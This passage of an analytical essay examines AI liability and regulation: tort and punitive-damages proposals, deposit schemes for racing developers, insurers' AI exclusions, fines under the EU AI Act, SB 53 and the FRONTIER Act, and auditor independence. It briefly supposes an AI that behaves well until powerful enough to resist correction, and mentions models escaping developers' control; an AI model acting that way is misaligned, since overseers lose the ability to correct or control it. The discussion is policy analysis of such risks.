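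The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller if the damages would bankrupt it either way, as law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema. Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would spare the public $8 trillion in losses without saving the company any money.

Strict liability loses some of its advantage when a company couldn't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Suppose an $8 billion precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, taking it lowers the company's expected payment from $10 billion to $5 billion, a saving smaller than the precaution's cost. Under negligence, if courts require the precaution, taking it frees the company from the whole $10 billion, so the company takes it. A negligence rule can therefore get more care out of such a company, as long as the court knows which precautions to demand.

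Compulsory insurance would help with harms somewhat larger than a developer's assets, but probably not with the largest. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk before such a disaster happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer had been running that risk, courts could add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss.

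In the example above, courts cannot make the company pay for $90 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the same fault also has a 20% chance of first causing a smaller accident, with $50 million of damage. If a court then charged punitive damages of $450 billion, the company's expected payments would rise by 20% of that, or $90 billion. The company could afford the damages and would now have a reason to buy the $20 billion precaution. But if the smaller accident had only a 5% chance, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. In this example, punitive damages can cover the full $90 billion only if the smaller accident is at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

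Current American law is very different from this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they would be 9,000 times the compensation. By February 2026, Weil was proposing punitive damages together with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

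The calculation also requires a probability that nobody knows. If the court assumed a 1% chance of catastrophe and the true chance were 0.1%, it would charge about ten times too much. Weil could fairly reply that courts now treat the probability as zero, which is a worse estimate.

A harder problem is that some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. Weil concedes that his scheme deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and he is not sure that any politically viable policy would do much about the others. One example would be an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

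Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would tie damages to how far the precautions against a small accident would also prevent the large one. That is sensible, but courts would have another quantity to estimate. A company facing a $450 billion penalty also has a strong reason to hide a near miss.

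Weil's article for LawAI, a research institute, describes another limit of liability. A developer that pushes ahead may cause its rivals to hurry, but courts can't reasonably make it pay for the harm they then do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. He is right that liability puts a price on risk, but this matters least for the disasters he worries about most, because the price is so hard to collect.

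### Collecting the money before a catastrophe

In Tan's race model, the threat of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter either of the two developers, because each would suffer it no matter which one deployed. A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys can deter them, because a developer can avoid it by waiting.

Let *I* be the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the AI is safe, *D* what a catastrophe costs each developer, and *F* a penalty that the deployer owes if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the winner takes everything, a developer deploys once the AI is worth more than

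(*I* + (1 − *π*)*F*)/*π*

The two developers together would gain from deployment only if the AI were worth more than

(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

where the 2 is there because both of them suffer the catastrophe. The two thresholds are equal when *F* = 2*D*. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

For example, suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of two developers $100 billion. Without a penalty, a developer deploys once the AI is worth $12.5 billion, although it expects to lose money overall unless the AI is worth at least $37.5 billion. A $100 billion penalty raises the deployment threshold to $37.5 billion, and a $200 billion penalty raises it to $62.5 billion, where the two developers together break even.

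A penalty due after a global catastrophe is worthless because there may be no court left to impose it and nobody to receive it. Tan therefore proposes that the developer hand over the money in advance, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, which sets aside money to be forfeited if a defined event occurs. The event would be deployment without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed.

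This makes the required sum smaller than Tan's rule implies. In the formula, the developer pays only if the AI is unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. If a developer always forfeits its deposit by deploying without a certificate, a $40 billion deposit deters as well as a $200 billion penalty. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and a fifth of that would usually be too much as well. But the deposit might be realistic for disasters that society would survive, and even a partial deposit raises the point at which a developer deploys.

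A developer that expects to dominate the world might willingly pay any deposit, so Tan also suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the AI's value. In the example, a 40% share would raise the point of deployment to $62.5 billion, even without a penalty.

A government has to enforce Tan's deposit, and no government has power over every developer. Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A "matchmaker" would help developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee equal to the extra expected harm from their faster progress, and spend the money on safety research. In the model, this eventually stops developers from racing at a loss, unless too much of the research also makes AI more capable, in which case arranging more deals doesn't help. The fee also grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. If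 an honest fee exceeded what developers gained by cooperating, they would stay away and the matchmaker would have no money.

Rewards may work better than penalties in some AI development races. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy succeeds. Those who ignore safety move faster but may lose everything they have earned. If they move 1.5 times as fast, developers' individual and collective interests conflict only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Penalizing unsafe developers by slowing them down helps in that range, but below it the penalty holds back progress that would have benefited developers overall. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem in several scenarios. But a disaster in this model harms only the developer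 that took the risk, so outsiders might welcome some penalties that are excessive by the model's measure.

### AI liability in late 2026

Most of the prominent cases about physical harm involve chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court let a product liability claim against the developer go ahead. If a chatbot is a product, victims can argue that its design was defective, as they would with a car. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

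The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company replied that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. More families have sued since. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a case from June 2026. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. That month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed her schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove in many of the cases because a person in crisis usually has other troubles.

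A single verdict may not change developers' behavior much. The $29 million award over one Boeing crash victim equals about five hours of OpenAI's revenue. Cases that combine many claims cost more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action over pirated books, and Sellers reports that the company's insurance didn't cover the full amount. American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each infringed work, so the authors could claim damages without proving how much each had lost. Lawmakers could set similar minimums for other harms that are spread thinly across many people.

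Some statutes already make it easier to sue. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people harmed by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation. A European Union directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. The victim still has to show a defect, so this is narrower than liability for all the harm an AI causes.

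Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

- The AI LEAD Act would let people sue in federal court over defective design, failure to warn and strict liability. A company that merely uses an AI system could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
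- A draft called the Trump America AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, while overriding some state rules, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
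- The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the Great American act, released it in October, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Third parties matter because they never signed a contract with the developer or chose to accept the risk. The override of state laws could instead make developers less liable if its final wording covers the ordinary state injury law that most of these families rely on. Meanwhile, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to shape the states' own rules by seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

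### Insurers are pulling back

Insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks by July 2026, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance brokers that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered. Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says this could lead to disputes over claims.

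A few insurers have added coverage for AI, including some underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who have covered losses from faulty chatbots since 2025. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in the problem, though the trade press broadly agrees with her.

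When insurers exclude harm caused by AI, a rich developer may become more careful because it has to pay for the harm itself, but a small company may be unable to pay its victims. Nor does any insurer inspect the company's safety or charge it more for recklessness, as compulsory insurance is supposed to ensure. A government could hardly make developers buy cover that nobody sells. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the US government to help build a market for AI insurance, though his stated aim is to speed up adoption.

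### When a charge weakens a norm

Charging for harm could backfire if people start to see the charge as permission. The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The figures below, which average the results across centres, are late collections per centre per week:

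| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when families were charged for it and didn't fall when the charge ended. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in another ten centres, with the largest increases among families who had often been late before.

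One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. Before it, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. Afterwards, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced.

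*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 under a different kind of fine in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. The town had consulted parents, explained how lateness affected staff, and made the fine rise with the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude children in extreme cases. The study has no control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Still, it suggests that the Haifa result depends on the fine being small and flat, with no harsher penalty to follow.

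The effect should be weaker for companies than for parents, because companies already compare costs and gains, and their lawyers usually know the likely penalties. But the people who make a company's decisions can still feel guilt. Suppose the leader of the firm in the release example would have waited out of conscience, giving up $5 million. A $3 million fine lowers the value of early release from $95 million to $92 million, still more than the $90 million from waiting. If she now feels that paying the fine settles the matter, she will release early because of a fine that was meant to prevent it.

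A charge of $25 million would make her wait no matter how she felt. The danger is therefore greatest where the charge is small and people were acting mainly out of conscience, as may be the case when a tester decides whether to report a doubt that nobody else would discover. Negligence liability may weaken conscience less than a tax or strict liability would, because a court that finds a company negligent says publicly that the company did wrong.

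## Binding rules and their enforcement

Parents at the Haifa day-care centres could buy extra time for 10 shekels. A binding rule instead forbids the unwanted choice, and its penalty is meant to deter people, not to sell them permission. But a company that can easily afford the penalty may still treat it as a price. Whether a rule works therefore depends on how much a company gains from a breach, how likely the regulator is to discover it, and what happens once it is discovered.

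### Why rivals can all gain from a rule

In the release example, the firm loses $10 million by waiting because its rivals pick up customers in the meantime. Suppose it has one rival in the same position, and a rule makes both of them wait. Neither can now take customers from the other, so each loses only about $1 million from selling later. A firm that releases while its rival waits would take in $109 million. After subtracting the $5 million of expected harm that a firm bears when it releases early, the firm's results in millions of dollars are:

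| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm waits | 99 | 90 |
| Firm releases now | 104 | 95 |

Without a rule, the firm gets 5 more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. The same is true for its rival, so both release and each ends up with 95. If both obey a rule to wait, each gets 99, so each has a selfish reason to want the rule.

Each firm also has a selfish reason to break the rule. A firm that secretly releases a model without finishing its tests gets 104 instead of 99, the same gain of 5 as before the rule. A firm that suspects its rival of cheating expects only 90 from obeying, and may stop supporting the rule. Enforcement therefore protects honest firms as well as the public.

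### When a fine deters

Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it. A developer that cares only about money obeys if

*pF* > *G*

The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment standard in 1968. For a gain of $5 million, the $20 million fine discussed earlier meets this condition only when *p* is above 25%.

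This probability is lower than the chance that an inspector notices something wrong, because the regulator also has to prove the breach and defend the fine on appeal. If the chances of those three steps are 50%, 60% and 80%, *p* is 24%, and the $20 million fine falls just short.

A government can raise either *p* or *F*. Raising the fine is cheaper because it takes no extra inspectors. But a company can't pay more than it has, judges hesitate to ruin a company over a missed test, and a larger fine gives the company more reason to hide the evidence. More inspection also allows inspectors to discover a missing test and order the company to run it before anybody gets hurt.

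### Five kinds of rule

Rules for AI developers differ in which choice they change, and so in how a developer could obey them and still do harm.

| Rule on | Choice it changes | How harm could still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | The developer publishes a bad test result and releases anyway |
| Testing | Whether to look for faults | The tests miss the fault, or the developer ignores it |
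| Licensing | Whether to release, or even train, a model | The model meets a standard that overlooks the danger |
| Computing power | How large a training run to start | Better methods make a smaller model dangerous |
| Speed | How fast to make models more capable | The developer hides some of its research |

Disclosure interferes least with a developer's work, but it changes the decision to release a model only if someone reacts to what the developer publishes, for example a customer who refuses to buy an untested model. Licensing affects that decision directly, but it requires an official to know what a safe model looks like, which is difficult when people will use the same model to write contracts, plan experiments and give medical advice.

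In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work in the United States, and warn that each can miss the harm it is aimed at. For example, a rule might require developers to mark AI-generated output with a hidden signature, although experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. On biological weapons, they found that Wikipedia gave somebody planning a pandemic much the same pointers as a chatbot, and they suggest that controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials may be more effective. Their comparison used early models, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable ones of 2026. But the suggestion about laboratories still holds, because an attacker needs materials however good the instructions are.

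Computing power has the advantage of being physical. Just Security points out that an inspector can visit a data centre much like a laboratory that handles dangerous substances. So far, the main use of computing power's physical nature has been US export controls on advanced chips, which aim to hold back China, not to make AI models safer.

In Gan's race model, a common rule reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety research did. A limit on speed comes closest to that rule, but none of the laws and bills described below contains one.

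### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documents about each model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

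The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and education, where the likely harms are unfair decisions about individuals. It requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The Commission argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Until the duties begin, someone rejected by a biased hiring system can't rely on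 them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

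New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework promised. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own written promises, so vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and the company can also change what it promises.

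The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the main bills in Congress would replace them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most prominent of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. It has three levels of duties, each adding to the one before (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

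| Developer | Who counts | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
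| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

A new official in the Commerce Department would write the detailed requirements and license the outside bodies. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

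The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still exists. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

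Two details in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would weaken it. The outside body judges precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the amounts in the release example were 1,000 times larger, early release would be worth $100 billion and add a one-in-ten chance of a $300 billion disaster. The benefits would exceed the expected harm of $30 billion, so early release could pass, although waiting would be worth $90 billion without the added danger. The test compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but the choice is usually between releasing it now and releasing it later. Officials might correct this through the minimum requirements they set for assessments.

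The official may raise the computing threshold of 10^26 calculations but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, three other representatives published a competing outline, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The United States currently has no federal law of this kind.

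### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluation and override state laws on catastrophic AI risk. But the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model without persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

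Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape their developers' control, and on AI that automates AI research.

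Anthropic has a fair reason to distrust officials after its dispute with the US military, and requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a hostile administration to shut down a company's product on a pretext. The FRONTIER Act instead lets an order take effect quickly, but the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary has to justify it, and then appeal to a court. That seems the better compromise when the risk is by definition imminent, because many people could die if a court is slow to act, whereas a mistaken order would lose the company some weeks of sales.

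Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the wording. In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than intended, and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

### Are the fines large enough?

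SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation equals less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at about $185 million a day.

To apply the deterrence condition, suppose a developer of that size releases a model without the two more weeks of testing that its safety framework promised. If the new model accounts for 5% of its revenue, the company gains about $9.25 million a day, or $130 million over two weeks. This overstates the gain, because some of the money would be spent on running the model. The EU fine depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2025 was less than a twelfth of the 2026 figure, which implies at most $5.7 billion over a year, and 3% of that is about $170 million.

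| Breach | Maximum fine | Chance of paying it needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not possible |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | Not possible |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for two weeks | $14 million | Not possible |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for a year | $365 million | 36% |
| EU AI Act | $170 million | 76% |

"Not possible" means that the gain would exceed the fine even if the company were certain to pay. Several violations at once would raise the totals, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine usefully grows while a breach stays hidden. The EU's percentage-based fine rises with a company's size, but with a delay that matters when revenue grows twelvefold in a year. If the company's revenue stayed at the 2026 rate, the maximum EU fine would rise to about $2 billion the next year, and a 6% chance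 of paying it would be enough to offset the gain.

Even a fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order might not deter a company by itself. It slightly exceeds the $9.25 million a day that obeying would cost in this example, but if the suspended model brought in half the company's revenue, obeying would cost more than $90 million a day. The threat of prison for wilful violations is therefore more important than the fine. It also applies to the people who make the decision, whom a fine on the company may not affect.

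Publicity could cost a listed company more than any of these fines. If news of a violation took 1% off the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose $15 billion. Investors might not react that way, since a faster launch can also please them. But the possibility of such a loss gives disclosure laws more force than their small penalties suggest, provided someone finds the violation.

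### Do companies want rules to shut out rivals?

Large AI companies have repeatedly asked for regulation, and many people suspect their motives. Just Security argues that the largest companies hope favorable rules will secure their position and raise competitors' costs. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making the industry more concentrated and less transparent.

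The suspicion has good precedents. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and in 40 years never approved a new carrier for the main routes. Fixed compliance costs favor large companies. If complying with a rule costs any developer $10 million a year, a company with Anthropic's revenue would hardly notice, but one with $50 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it.

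The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, not safety, and flying kept getting safer after Congress ended that control, so safe flying evidently did not depend on protecting established airlines from competition.

In October 2026 Alexander called the capture story about AI "clearly false". He cites warnings that company leaders gave before they had companies, and a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full time. People with no stake in excluding competitors are therefore just as worried as those with one.

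This is convincing evidence that companies didn't invent the danger. It is weaker evidence about the rules they propose, because someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still prefer the version of a law that suits her company. The economist Bruce Yandle called such mixed support "bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday alcohol sales benefited both Baptists, who wanted them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally.

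Companies might also want rules to restrain themselves. In the table of two firms, each gains 4 when a rule makes both wait. A firm with that motive wants a rule that its strongest rivals can't evade, and accepts strict enforcement against itself in exchange, whereas a firm that wants to keep out newcomers prefers rules that are expensive for small companies and easy for large ones. The details of what a company lobbies for are therefore better evidence of its motive than its warnings.

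Anthropic's draft fits neither motive well, because self-certified evaluators wouldn't keep many newcomers out or hold rivals to a strict standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will fail to enforce them against everyone. If he is right, the more immediate danger of corporate influence is that the law will be too weak to bind anyone.

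The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address much of the concern about small companies. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A startup wouldn't need a framework or an audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI, by which time it could afford both. Requiring a licence to train models would create a much higher barrier. In some of the race models, having fewer competitors makes AI safer, but those models leave out what customers would lose from higher prices and less choice.

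### What regulation costs

Regulators usually know less about a model than its developer does. If they set the wrong test, companies will spend money passing it and the danger will remain. Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but control is slow and expensive by the time the harm is clear. Just Security notes that Collingridge recommended keeping decisions flexible and reversible. The FRONTIER Act follows this advice by requiring officials to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, while Anthropic's draft has no such requirement. Regulators can also use what developers know by making them show that a model is safe, so that officials don't have to prove it is dangerous. Officials still need enough expertise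 to recognise a bad argument, and they have to outbid AI companies for the people who have it.

Strict rules also delay useful products. Suppose ten models are ready for release, one has a fault that would do $300 million of harm, and testing would find it. If waiting costs the users of each model $4 million, a rule that makes all ten wait costs $40 million and prevents $300 million of harm. If only one model in 100 had such a fault, making all 100 wait would cost $400 million to prevent the same harm. This is an argument for concentrating on the riskiest models, as the thresholds in all these laws are meant to do. But computing power is only a rough guide to risk, and Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registering models may not match the risk they pose.

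Developers can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving to a country with weaker rules, because it applies to any company that offers its model in the EU. Few would give up a market of 450 million people to avoid writing a safety report, but they might do so to avoid a long delay in a race they thought decisive. A foreign developer that releases its model as a free download has no European sales to lose, and the Act doesn't cover models built solely for military use. Market access is therefore a good way to enforce rules on commercial products but a poor way to enforce a limit on the speed of development, which would have to bind the rivals that developers fear most.

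### How the laws meet the five conditions

Few of the duties in these laws affect the decision to release a model. Developers do not need permission to release a general-purpose model in Europe or the United States, whereas an aircraft maker needs it before its plane can carry passengers. The Commission's power to withdraw a model and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do affect that decision, and the orders could also stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. But both powers depend on an official learning of the danger in time, and "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a risk that may build up over months of development.

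The laws bind every large developer within their territory, but not foreign developers that don't operate there. Their weakest point is detection, because most of what officials learn comes from reports that the developer writes, and a company willing to skip a test may also be willing to describe it vaguely. SB 53's whistleblower protection helps, because employees can take a warning to the state if executives ignore it. The other source is outside auditors, whom the developer would choose and pay under the FRONTIER Act.

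Enforcers have no share in a developer's profits, but some have an interest in the industry's success. The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. This would recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

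## Independent audits and who pays for them

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would learn much of what they know about a developer from auditors the developer had hired. An audit lets someone outside a company check whether it did what a rule or its own promises required. For example, if a company's safety framework promises six weeks of testing, an auditor who reads the test logs may find that the testers had only four. That finding, like a developer's own disclosures, matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

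### How a developer's incentives reach its auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If it also pays the auditor, it can hint at a larger contract next year or switch auditors after an unwelcome report. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a dispute over Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the following year, when its losses and hidden debts came to light.

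AI developers can also influence auditors in ways that don't involve money. They decide which models, records and employees an auditor can see, so an honest auditor may still miss a problem. They may also control what the auditor publishes. Even auditors who refuse all payment depend on the developer to invite them back.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped its tests. Future work for this developer is worth $4 million to her firm, and an honest report would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, so honesty costs the firm $2 million on average. If she lies, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the firm $20 million in other business, or $1 million on average. Lying pays. A firm that cares only about money will report truthfully if

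*dL* > *qW*

where *d* is the chance that someone discovers a false report, *L* is what the firm then loses, *W* is the value of future work for the developer, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that work. If somebody else chose the auditor, *q* would fall to zero and even a small risk of discovery would be enough. If a second team rechecked one report in five and always caught a lie, *d* would be at least 20%, and lying would cost $4 million on average.

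### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested changes of this kind on auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits a year.

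The safeguards barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

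- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

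Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups across all the pollutants they measured.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
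| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

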